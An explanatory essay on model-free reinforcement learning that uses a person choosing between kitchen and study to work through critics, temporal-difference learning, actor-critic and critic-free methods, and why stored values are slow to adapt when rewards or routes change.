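# Habits in model-free reinforcement learning: how a critic trains them and why they break when the world changes

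## Habits, values and the argument for brittleness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being shown the correct behaviour. Psychologists studied this kind of learning in animals long before computer scientists wrote algorithms for it, and the two fields share much of their vocabulary. Both distinguish behaviour that repeats what was rewarded in the past from behaviour based on predicting what an action will do. The two are hard to tell apart while the world stays as it was during learning. When something changes, behaviour based on prediction can adjust at once, while behaviour that repeats the past may continue unchanged.

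### A person in a hall

Suppose a person is standing in the hall of a house. One door leads to the kitchen, where there is a snack in the fridge, and another leads to the study, where there is a half-read book. The person is the *agent*, the one who learns and acts. The hall, kitchen and study are *states*, the situations the agent can be in. Going through a door, opening the fridge and reading are *actions*. The snack brings a *reward* of 10, the book brings a reward of 2, and walking through a door brings none.

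A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives each action $a$ a probability in each state $s$. Someone who nearly always heads for the kitchen has a policy that puts a probability close to 1 on that door. Learning aims at a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, interprets it in three ways: the agent may care more about the near future, the episode may have a fixed chance of ending at every step, or $\gamma$ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the trip from the hall to the snack has a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the trip to the book has a return of 1.8.

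*Value* is the return an agent can expect. $V(s)$ is the expected return from a state, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking a particular action there and following the policy afterwards. One equation connects them:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. Walking to the kitchen earns no immediate reward, but its value in the hall is 9 because the kitchen leads to later reward.

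An agent can arrive at that 9 in two ways. A *model-based* agent knows where each door leads and what is there. It calculates the value on the spot by *look-ahead*, following the path from the kitchen to the fridge to the snack and discounting the snack's 10 to 9. A *model-free* agent has no explicit model of the house. Each time it walks through the kitchen door, it adjusts its stored value for that door by a fraction of the *prediction error*, the difference between the value it predicted and the reward it received plus the value of the next state. After many walks the stored value settles near 9, and the agent can just read it out. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe the store as a look-up table or a function approximator, which in current AI systems is usually a neural network.

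Some model-free agents store a policy directly, such as a tendency to take the kitchen door. They often train with a *critic*, a component that learns to predict value. Training shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. In the simplest arrangement, the critic is used only for this, so an engineer could delete it after training and the policy would still run.

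Looking up a stored value takes almost no computation when choosing an action, but learning that value takes a lot of experience. Look-ahead needs less experience but much more computation because, as Jensen notes, the number of action sequences to consider grows exponentially with search depth.

### Where "habit" comes in

*Habit* is a term from psychology for a pattern of behaviour, whatever algorithm produces it. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) give the example of unlocking a phone with no plan to do anything on it. The situation triggers the action, and the person doesn't use what they know about its outcome. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv describe a person who has moved house and, deep in conversation with a friend, turns towards the old address.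 They call an action goal-directed if it adapts when its outcome loses value or no longer depends on the action, and habitual if it does not. They add that habits can depend on fine details of context, so someone walking home by habit can still turn left at the correct corner.

Much of neuroscience treats habit as the product of model-free learning. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning depends entirely on the value of outcomes, whereas a true habit is supposed to be indifferent to its outcome. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a journal editorial, responds that on both accounts people act on past rewards and not on their current goals. The objection seems right about the long run. A model-free agent that keeps finding the fridge empty will lower the value it has stored for going there and eventually stop, while a pure link between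 stimulus and response stores no value to lower. Just after the fridge is emptied, though, both accounts predict that the person still walks to the kitchen, and the argument for brittleness depends only on that prediction.

### The claim about brittle agents

Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have applied this idea to artificial agents. They argue that if a critic only trains the policy and plays no part in choosing actions, the resulting behaviour is often brittle in the way habits are. *Brittle* behaviour succeeds under the training conditions but fails after a change that a look-ahead agent with an up-to-date model would handle. An example of such a habit is opening the fridge for a snack when walking past it, without being hungry.

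With enough training and a system that generalises well enough, however, model-free learning can produce behaviour that adapts when the contingencies change. For example, a person may stop opening the fridge on a full stomach after learning that this brings no reward when the body signals fullness.

The wording does not quite match the example. A *contingency* is the dependence of a reward on an action. A full stomach changes how much the snack is worth, but going to the fridge still yields the snack as before. "The environment changed" can mean at least four things, and they call for different responses in the hall.

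| What changes | In the house | In the formalism | Best choice in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is worth less | The person has just eaten, and the snack is worth 0 | Reward | Study |
| The action no longer earns the outcome | A flatmate has emptied the fridge | Result of opening the fridge | Study |
| The route to the outcome changes | The kitchen door is locked, but a second door leads there from the study | Transitions between rooms | Study, then on to the kitchen |
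| Only the appearance changes | Somebody has painted the kitchen green | What the agent observes | Kitchen |

Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, separate changes in the reward function from changes in the transition function, and count both a blocked passage and an action that no longer produces its outcome as transition changes. A modeller who attaches the reward directly to opening the fridge would instead code an empty fridge as a reward change. A psychologist would still distinguish the empty fridge from a full stomach, because the person still wants the snack. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates reward changes from transition changes for artificial agents, calling success under a new reward function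 "task generalisation" and success under new transitions "dynamics generalisation". It notes that the traditional reinforcement learning problem assumes identical training and testing environments, which excludes both kinds of change.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 55 environments for testing whether trained policies cope with novelty. Of these, 42 varied the states an agent starts from and 29 varied what it observes, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. Most environments mixed several kinds of variation; one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. A good score on benchmarks like these is therefore mostly evidence about how a policy handles new layouts and appearances. It is only weak evidence about whether the policy would adapt if an outcome lost its value, as food does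 for an animal that has just eaten its fill.

The green kitchen differs from the other cases in the table because the right response is to keep behaving as before. A policy fails there by changing its behaviour when nothing relevant has changed. Look-ahead helps only if the agent recognises the green room as the kitchen.

It also matters where the agent encounters the change. If the kitchen door will not open, the agent is disappointed in the hall, where it makes the choice that needs correcting, but if the fridge is empty, it is disappointed one step later, in the kitchen. Musial and colleagues tested such distant changes. Their 520 participants learned routes through a ten-state environment, then encountered altered rewards or transitions while starting from states in the middle, and finally chose from the beginning again. A model-free learner should fail every version of this test, and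 a standard model-based learner should pass them all. The participants' behaviour matched neither prediction, nor a simple mixture of the two, so the division into model-free and model-based learning does not cover every possibility.

### The argument in steps

The case for expecting brittle behaviour rests on three premises.

1. The agent acts from stored values or action tendencies and does not predict the outcomes of its actions.
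2. Those values and tendencies change only through prediction errors that the agent experiences.
3. Nothing in the input the agent uses signals the change.

Therefore, after a change, the old behaviour continues until enough new experience accumulates.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A stored policy is a function from inputs to action probabilities, so the same input gives the same probabilities unless the function changes, and by the second premise only new experience can change it. So the person who has just eaten stands in the hall, reads out 9 for the kitchen and 1.8 for the study, and goes to the kitchen. One can only dispute whether the premises hold for a given agent.

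The second premise is less obvious than it looks, because people can hear about a change without experiencing it. Suppose the flatmate calls out that the fridge is empty. Drummond and Niv explain that this does not help a model-free learner, because a stored value sums up everything that used to follow the action and the algorithm keeps no record of the parts. The learner cannot tell how much of the 9 came from the fridge, so it cannot subtract that amount. A model-based agent changes one entry in its model and recomputes. Russek and colleagues stress that this difference is categorical and not a matter of learning speed. Once it has learned of the change, the model-based agent can choose correctly on its next visit to the hall, whereas the model-free agent must generally first travel from the hall to where the change occurred.

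The notation of Kirk and colleagues shows how much the argument depends on the third premise. They add a context $c$ that stays fixed within an episode and can set the rewards, the transitions and the appearance of things. Suppose $c$ is "hungry" or "full". A policy $\pi(a|s)$ receives only the room, so it has to treat a hungry person and a full one alike. A policy $\pi(a|s,c)$ can keep separate tendencies for the two, and after some experience of both it will send the full person to the study without any look-ahead. This explains the qualification about the full stomach, since a person can feel fullness and it is therefore part of the input. Kirk and colleagues also note that where the reward varies, a policy often needs some indication of the current goal, as an autonomous vehicle needs its destination. The signal alone is not enough, however, because an agent that was hungry on every training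 day has had no chance to learn what fullness implies.

Memory can have a similar effect. If the policy's input includes the recent history of states, actions and rewards, an empty fridge can change the agent's behaviour ten minutes later while the policy's weights stay fixed.

### What "model-free" leaves open

The remaining premise is that the agent does not predict outcomes. This is true of a look-up table by construction, but calling a deep network "model-free" does not establish it. The term describes how the network was trained, which was from experienced reward, without an explicit model or search procedure. The network might still have learned to predict outcomes internally.

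In at least one case, contrary to the premise, model-free training has produced what is by any reasonable standard look-ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent network trained this way to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could read off from its internal activity, square by square, where it was going to push boxes later in the game. They watched these plans form and change when a route proved infeasible, and they could steer what the network did by editing them. This shows that model-free training can produce look-ahead, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, because the study covers one architecture in one puzzle game, chosen because it rewards planning.

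An agent's good performance under familiar conditions doesn't show whether it is habitual or goal-directed. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post on AI alignment, describes two noughts-and-crosses players that play identically, although one searches through the possible moves and the other looks them up in a giant table. To tell them apart, someone has to change the rules of the game or examine how they choose their moves. A reply to the post argues that powerful model-free systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games, still seem fairly goal-directed, and that habitual and goal-directed cognition lie on a smooth spectrum. The spectrum is plausible, but the impression of goal-directedness is weaker evidence, because a policy trained on an enormous variety of positions could give that impression with or without look-ahead.

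## How a critic learns values and trains behaviour

A critic starts with no information about the house, so every stored value is initially 0, and it learns from the errors in its own predictions. To simplify the arithmetic, the snack is now worth 1 instead of 10, and the book 0.2 instead of 2.

### The prediction error

Written as a formula, the prediction error on a single step is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

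A positive $\delta$ means that the step went better than the critic predicted. The critic then corrects its estimate by a fraction of this error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*. Jensen derives the rule by squaring the average error and adjusting $V(s)$ slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. The update uses the one step the agent experienced in place of the average over all possible steps, and the differences average out over many small updates. The method is called *temporal-difference learning* because it compares predictions made at successive moments. It also involves *bootstrapping*, which means that the critic uses the next prediction to correct the current one, without waiting to see the whole return.

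In this example, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.2$, and the person always goes to the kitchen. Each visit has two steps. Walking through the door brings no reward, and opening the fridge brings the snack and ends the visit.

On the first visit, the error at the door is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, because the kitchen's value is still 0. The error at the fridge is $1 - 0 = 1$, which raises the kitchen's value to 0.2, while the value of going there from the hall stays at 0. On the second visit, the error at the door is $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0 = 0.18$, so the value of going to the kitchen rises to $0.2 \times 0.18 = 0.036$. The error at the fridge is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, which raises the kitchen's value to 0.36.

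| Visit | Error at the door | Error at the fridge | Kitchen afterwards | Going there from the hall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.64 | 0.488 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.369 | 0.410 | 0.672 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 0.134 | 0.893 | 0.562 |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.988 | 0.838 |

The values approach 1 and 0.9. The error at the fridge shrinks from the start, while the error at the door grows for the first five visits before shrinking, so the error moves backward from the snack to the events that predict it. Dopamine neurons show a similar shift. If the person came in from the street each time, the front door would have no value until the third visit, and then only 0.0065. Each extra step between an action and its reward delays any credit for the action by at least one more visit.

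Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this slowness as a drawback of one-step methods. One remedy is to count several real rewards before using a prediction. With a two-step target, the door's value would rise to $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ on the first visit.

### Turning values into behaviour

The critic so far only predicts. The *actor*, another name for the policy, has adjustable parameters $\theta$, which in a neural network are its weights. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, training changes them like this:

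$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient term is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and $\beta$ is the actor's learning rate. The *advantage* $\hat{A}$ is an estimate of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

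Suppose the critic's values have settled but the person still picks each door half the time. Going to the kitchen is worth 0.9 and going to the study 0.18, so the hall is worth their average, 0.54. The kitchen door's advantage is therefore 0.36 and the study door's is −0.36. Whichever door the person picks, the update shifts the policy towards the kitchen.

Without a critic, the simplest method weights each update by the return itself. Both returns are positive, so a person who picks the study becomes more inclined to pick it again. Over many visits the person still comes to prefer the kitchen, because its updates have five times the weight, but many individual updates make the worse choice more likely. Subtracting $V(s)$ from the return removes much of this noise and leaves the average update unchanged. A quantity subtracted for this purpose is called a *baseline*.

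As the person comes to take the kitchen door nearly every time, the value of the hall rises towards 0.9 and the advantage of taking that door falls towards 0. A well-trained actor's preferences therefore barely change as long as things go as expected.

The actor still needs an estimate of the advantage from experience. The prediction error can serve as one. If the critic's values are correct, $\delta$ averages out to exactly the advantage, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. If they are not, it may be better to look at later errors too. *Generalised advantage estimation* adds these up with shrinking weights:

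$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. On the first visit to the kitchen, the errors were 0 at the door and 1 at the fridge. With $\lambda = 0$, the door's advantage includes only the error at the door, so the actor learns nothing about the door. With $\lambda = 1$, the door gets an advantage of 0.9, which is the whole observed return minus the critic's estimate for the hall. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it gets 0.855.

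### Delayed reward and a mistaken critic

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 relies on what really happened, but this can make it hard to tell how much one choice contributed. If twenty other choices come between the kitchen door and the snack, the final return reflects all of them, along with any luck on the way. AI researchers call the difficulty of separating these contributions the *credit assignment problem*. A critic that has already learned the kitchen's value can evaluate the door as soon as the person has walked through it, so critics are most useful when reward is rare or late.

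The drawback is that the actor also learns from the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic wrongly values the study at 1.5, perhaps because it resembles a room that once had cake in it. With $\lambda = 0$ and the hall at 0.54, walking into the study produces an error of $0.9 \times 1.5 - 0.54 = 0.81$. That is more than double the kitchen's 0.36, so the actor learns to prefer the study. With $\lambda = 1$, the same walk gives $0.18 - 0.54 = -0.36$, which is correct. A mistake about the hall's value would do less harm than one about a room the actor can enter from it, because it shifts the advantage of both doors equally and cancels out on average.

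A critic that uses a look-up table soon corrects such a mistake, because it lowers its estimate when the person reaches the study and finds only a book. A neural network may be unable to represent the right values, or may keep reintroducing the error as it learns about other rooms. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of systematic error, called *bias*, worse than noise. More data averages out noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

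### Two heads on one network

In deep reinforcement learning, the actor and critic are often two outputs of the same network. In A3C, the actor-critic method from a 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues, many copies of the agent played Atari games in parallel. The network passed the screen image through shared layers, the last with 256 units, and then split into two outputs. The *policy head* gave a probability for each joystick action, and the *value head* gave a single number, the expected return from that screen.

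Each head has its own training objective. The value head minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the return it should have predicted. The policy head follows the advantage-weighted update above, usually with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, so that it doesn't settle too early on one action. When the heads share layers, a single formula has to combine these terms. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, maximises

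$$L^{CLIP} - c_1\,(V_\theta(s) - V^{targ})^2 + c_2\,S$$

where $S$ is the variety bonus and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance. $L^{CLIP}$ is the actor's term with a limit on how far one round of training can usefully move an action's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, an action that had a probability of 0.5 gains nothing further from being pushed above 0.6. The limit matters a good deal. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. (The two heads were separate networks in that test.)

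*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that when two objectives share layers, features learned for one can help the other, but the objectives may change the shared layers in different directions and by different amounts.

When the agent acts, the value head plays no part, even if its estimate is very good. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained with PPO to play the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. The agent picks its cards from the policy's scores, with no search at decision time, and wins 73% of games at the highest difficulty. When a run it will win is compared with one it will lose, its value estimate on entering the final fights is higher for the winning run about 93% of the time.

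What the critic learned can remain in the features the policy uses even after the value head is deleted, because the value head's errors shaped the layers it shared with the policy during training.

### Three uses of a critic

Besides training a policy, a learned value can choose actions directly. *Q-learning* learns $Q(s,a)$ for every action, using the best available action in the next state as its target:

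$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The agent then takes the action with the largest value, except for occasional random moves to explore. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate these values. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari games from raw screen images. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

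Among DeepMind's early Atari agents, A3C had a critic as an extra head of the network, but DQN did not. DQN had one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each output estimated that action's value. It had no policy head. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) described an intermediate design that split the network into one stream for the value of the state and another for the advantages of the actions, but it was still a Q-network. A3C introduced separate policy and value heads to DeepMind's Atari agents in 2016. The difference matters here because DQN could not choose actions without its value estimates.

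AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses the critic in a third way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it one network with two outputs, a probability for each move and a value $v$ for the position. Before each move, the program uses the rules of the game to simulate possible continuations. The move probabilities guide the search towards promising lines, and $v$ scores the position where each line stops. The program then plays a move that the search explored often. The value output lets the search stop well before the end of the game, which is why the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as controlling the depth of the search tree.

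AlphaZero's search also helps train its network. The value output learns to match the final result of each game, and the move probabilities learn to match the search's choices. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program at the time, and lost none of their 100 games.

### Learning without a critic

An agent can learn without a critic. REINFORCE, a family of methods from 1992, weights each action by the return that followed. In its plain form, it is as noisy as the two-door example. Averaging over more experience reduces the noise, and so does a baseline that needs no learned values.

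Language models have made this approach popular again. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often arrives only at the end, when a program checks the answer. PPO was the standard method at first. Its critic was typically a second model as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), which required much more memory and computation.

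Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes muddled steps in a correct solution more likely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step with a separate reward model, which worked better than scoring only the whole answer.

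After DeepSeek's R1 model showed how well GRPO could train reasoning, most open-source developers stopped using critics. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) extended the idea beyond language models, matching or exceeding PPO on a set of standard benchmarks without a learned critic. According to classical theory, such methods should struggle when rewards come after thousands of tokens. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that they work because the backward pass that updates the actor already carries something like value information from later tokens to earlier ones. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because the derivation treats text as continuous when it is discrete.

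In 2026 several groups returned to critics and tried to fix them. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so any sound method should reach nearly full marks. After they changed PPO's limit on updates, training was stable with $\lambda = 1$. It became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$, when the critic's predictions began to enter the actor's updates. One cause was that the critic predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, where all rewards had to fall. Another was that its training targets contained its own earlier predictions. It matched those targets almost perfectly while training remained unstable, so the match was little evidence that its predictions were accurate. After they fixed both faults and made some further changes, their method equalled or beat a group-based one on larger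 tasks while sampling one answer per question instead of sixteen.

*S3AC* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a larger, 35-billion-parameter model. Its actor-critic method maintained its performance with one answer per question, while the critic-free methods it tested declined after early gains. In both papers, the researchers proposing the new method also chose the baselines, so the broader comparison by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, is more informative about when a critic is worth having. They did more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks, mathematics and computer-terminal tasks, varying the *batch size* $B$, the number of attempts used in each update.

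Their explanation uses two numbers for each method. The first, $c$, is how closely its average update points in the ideal direction, with 1 for perfect agreement. The second, $\nu$, is how noisy single attempts are. The expected agreement of a whole batch is then roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Larger batches reduce the noise, but they cannot raise the result above $c$. In a hypothetical case, a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and a group comparison gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1000$. With 100 attempts per update, the result is 0.57 for the critic and 0.30 for the group comparison. The two are equal at 1,500 attempts, and at 10,000 the result is 0.80 for the critic and 0.95 for the group comparison.

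The experiments largely follow this pattern. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up or overtook it with large ones, especially where PPO relied heavily on its critic. On longer tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up. In a pendulum-balancing task, it overtook the most critic-reliant version of PPO at 256 attempts per update when episodes lasted 25 steps, but only at about 65,000 when they lasted 200. On the terminal tasks, the two were level at around 2,000 attempts, though Wei and colleagues could do only one training run per setting. Critics seem to be worth using when attempts are few or expensive, which is increasingly the case as language models take on longer jobs.

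### Whether the critic causes the brittleness

All of these comparisons measure how fast and how well a policy learns its training task. They don't test what the policy does when the snack is no longer worth having, but we can infer a good deal about that from how the methods are built.

| Method | Critic during training | Critic when acting | Explicit look-ahead when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, GRPO | No | No | No |
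| A3C, PPO | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes, it picks the action | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, it scores positions in the search | Yes |

Removing the critic doesn't make habits less brittle. Suppose someone learned to go to the kitchen by REINFORCE without a critic. They have a strong tendency to take the kitchen door but no prediction of what is behind it. If the snack loses its value while they are in the hall, that tendency is as out of date as one trained by a critic. A system with a critic can still look ahead, as AlphaZero does.

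Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, argue that storing results spares the agent a search through future possibilities but is also its main limitation. So habits are brittle because the agent acts on stored results, whether values or tendencies to act, without looking ahead.

The critic still matters, however. In DQN, the outdated values are the critic's own, and in an actor-critic that keeps training after a change, an outdated critic can train the actor on misleading signals for a while. AlphaZero also depends on its critic, because it relies on learned value estimates beyond the positions its search reaches. If a rule change altered which distant positions were winning, a search using the new rules would account for the consequences within its reach but misjudge the rest until the value output was retrained.

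## Why stored values miss a change that looking ahead would catch

Suppose the person in the hall has finished training. The snack is still worth 1 and the book is now worth a third of that, so going to the kitchen is worth 0.9 and going to the study 0.3. Then, at a friend's house, the person eats the same kind of snack, falls ill and no longer wants it. The snack is now worth 0, and the person learned this without going to their own kitchen.

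Daw and colleagues divide an agent's model into three parts: where actions lead, what is there, and how much that is worth to the agent. Only the last part has changed. A model-based agent sets the snack's value to 0. Back in the hall, it calculates $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ for the kitchen and $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.3$ for the study, so it goes to the study on its first attempt.

A model-free agent also had a prediction error, but it occurred at the friend's table, so it changed only the value of eating there. In the hall, the agent still reads out 0.9 and 0.3, so it goes to the kitchen. The first two premises of the argument for brittleness hold here: the agent acts on the 0.9 without predicting the snack, and it has not yet had an error on the way from the hall that could correct that value.

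### Eleven wasted trips

To see how long the mistake lasts, suppose the agent always takes the door with the higher stored value and keeps learning, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.2. On each visit it updates the hall before the kitchen, because it walks through the door before it opens the fridge.

On the first visit, the error at the door is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$, because the kitchen's stored value is still 1. The error at the fridge is $0 - 1 = -1$, which lowers the kitchen's value to 0.8. On the second visit, the error at the door is $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.9 = -0.18$, and the value of going to the kitchen falls for the first time, from 0.9 to 0.864.

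Every visit leaves the kitchen with 80% of its previous value, so after $n$ visits it is worth $0.8^n$. The door's value moves a fifth of the way towards 0.9 times whatever the kitchen was worth when the visit began. After $n$ visits it is

$$0.9\,(0.8^n + 0.2n \cdot 0.8^{n-1})$$

| Visits since the illness | Kitchen | Going there from the hall | Going to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
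| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.864 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.338 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.086 | 0.290 | 0.3 |

The stored value first falls below 0.3 after the eleventh visit. The person makes eleven trips for a snack they don't want and goes to the study on the twelfth.

Distance makes this worse. Like the good news during training, the bad news moves back by one step per visit, and each step passes on only a fifth of it at a time. If the choice itself produced the snack, with no room in between, five disappointments would be enough. From the hall it takes eleven. If the person had to choose at the front door, one step earlier, it would take 17, and one step before that, 22. (These figures assume that the alternative is always worth a third as much as the old favourite.)

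Changing the settings shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. With a learning rate of 1, the kitchen's value drops to 0 on the first visit and the door's on the second, but such an agent would overreact to every chance outcome. If the agent updated the door's value from the whole observed return instead of the kitchen's stored value, five visits would be enough. An agent that never makes the trip still learns nothing about it. In their simulations of similar tests, Russek and colleagues found that a learner that failed at one setting failed at all of them. An actor trained by a critic may take even longer, since it also has to unlearn its preference for the door.

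Looking one step ahead may not help either. An agent that looks ahead from the hall to the kitchen still relies on the kitchen's stored value of 1, so it makes the same mistake. Russek and colleagues gave one of their simulated learners this ability. After it had explored a maze at random, they repeatedly placed it at a rewarded spot, so it found the reward without walking there. Back at the start, it had no basis for choosing a direction.

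### Storing where actions lead

The 0.9 merges two facts: the door leads to the kitchen, and the kitchen contains something worth having. The *successor representation* stores these facts separately. For each state $s$, it records how often the agent can expect to be in every state $s'$ from then on, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

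The symbol $\mathbb{1}(s_t = s')$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The agent also stores $r(s')$, the immediate reward it expects in each state, and combines the two when it needs a value:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s')$$

*Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let $T$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the current policy. The values of all states are then $r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots$, the reward now plus the discounted reward one step later, and so on. Factoring out $r$ gives $(I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\,r$, and the part in brackets is $M$.

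In the house, the entries for someone about to take the kitchen door are 0.9 for the kitchen and 0 for the study, and for the study door they are reversed. Before the illness, the kitchen door was worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.9$. Afterwards, an agent that knows which snack is in its kitchen sets $r(\text{kitchen})$ to 0, and the same sum gives 0. The agent then goes to the study at once, as the model-based agent does, but without searching through future steps.

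The agent learns $M$ much as a critic learns values. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it corrects the whole row of predictions for $s$:

$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\,[\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in the position for $s$, which counts the current visit. The predictions are about places instead of rewards, but they are still stored, so they go out of date when the route changes.

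Suppose the snack is as good as ever but is in a pantry beyond the kitchen. A builder walls up the passage from the kitchen to the pantry and opens one from the study. The person comes in through the garden and finds the wall in the kitchen and the new passage in the study, which corrects their predictions for those two rooms. But they haven't walked from the hall since the change, so their prediction there is still higher for the kitchen door than for the study door. The next time they start in the hall, they take the kitchen door. A model-based agent combines the two discoveries and goes through the study.

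Russek and colleagues simulated this kind of change by adding a barrier to a maze. The learner encountered the barrier only by being placed right next to it. When returned to the start, a learner using the successor representation headed straight for the barrier, while one using full look-ahead took the detour.

The successor representation can fail even when only a reward changes, if the change calls for different behaviour further along. Suppose there is a cellar below the study that the person has never entered, and someone puts a cake worth 3 there. The person then finds the cake by entering the cellar from the street. They now know what the cellar is worth, but their stored predictions from the hall contain no visits to it, so the cake counts for $0 \times 3 = 0$. This is because $M$ describes where the agent will go if it keeps behaving as it did during learning. If the calculation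 assumes the old behaviour, recalculating $M$ from a model before every choice fixes the problem with the wall but not this one.

$M$ also takes more memory. A table of values has one number per state, whereas $M$ has one for every pair of states, so 1,000 states require a million entries.

### Rehearsing the change

*Dyna* keeps stored values but corrects them between real actions. It was proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

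In Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the agent learns a model of what each action leads to and uses it to generate imaginary experience. It picks a familiar step, such as walking from the hall to the kitchen, looks up the result in the model, and applies the ordinary prediction-error update as if it had just taken that step.

For a person who no longer likes the snack, eleven imagined trips change the stored value as much as eleven real ones would. But the model used to imagine those trips must include the snack's new value. An agent that replayed old memories with their old rewards would leave the stored value at 0.9.

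Replay can also let an agent learn from much less real experience when nothing has changed. In a six-by-nine maze, a Dyna agent that took 100 imagined steps for every real one generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without replay had learned only the last step before the goal, while the agent with replay had worked out most of the route.

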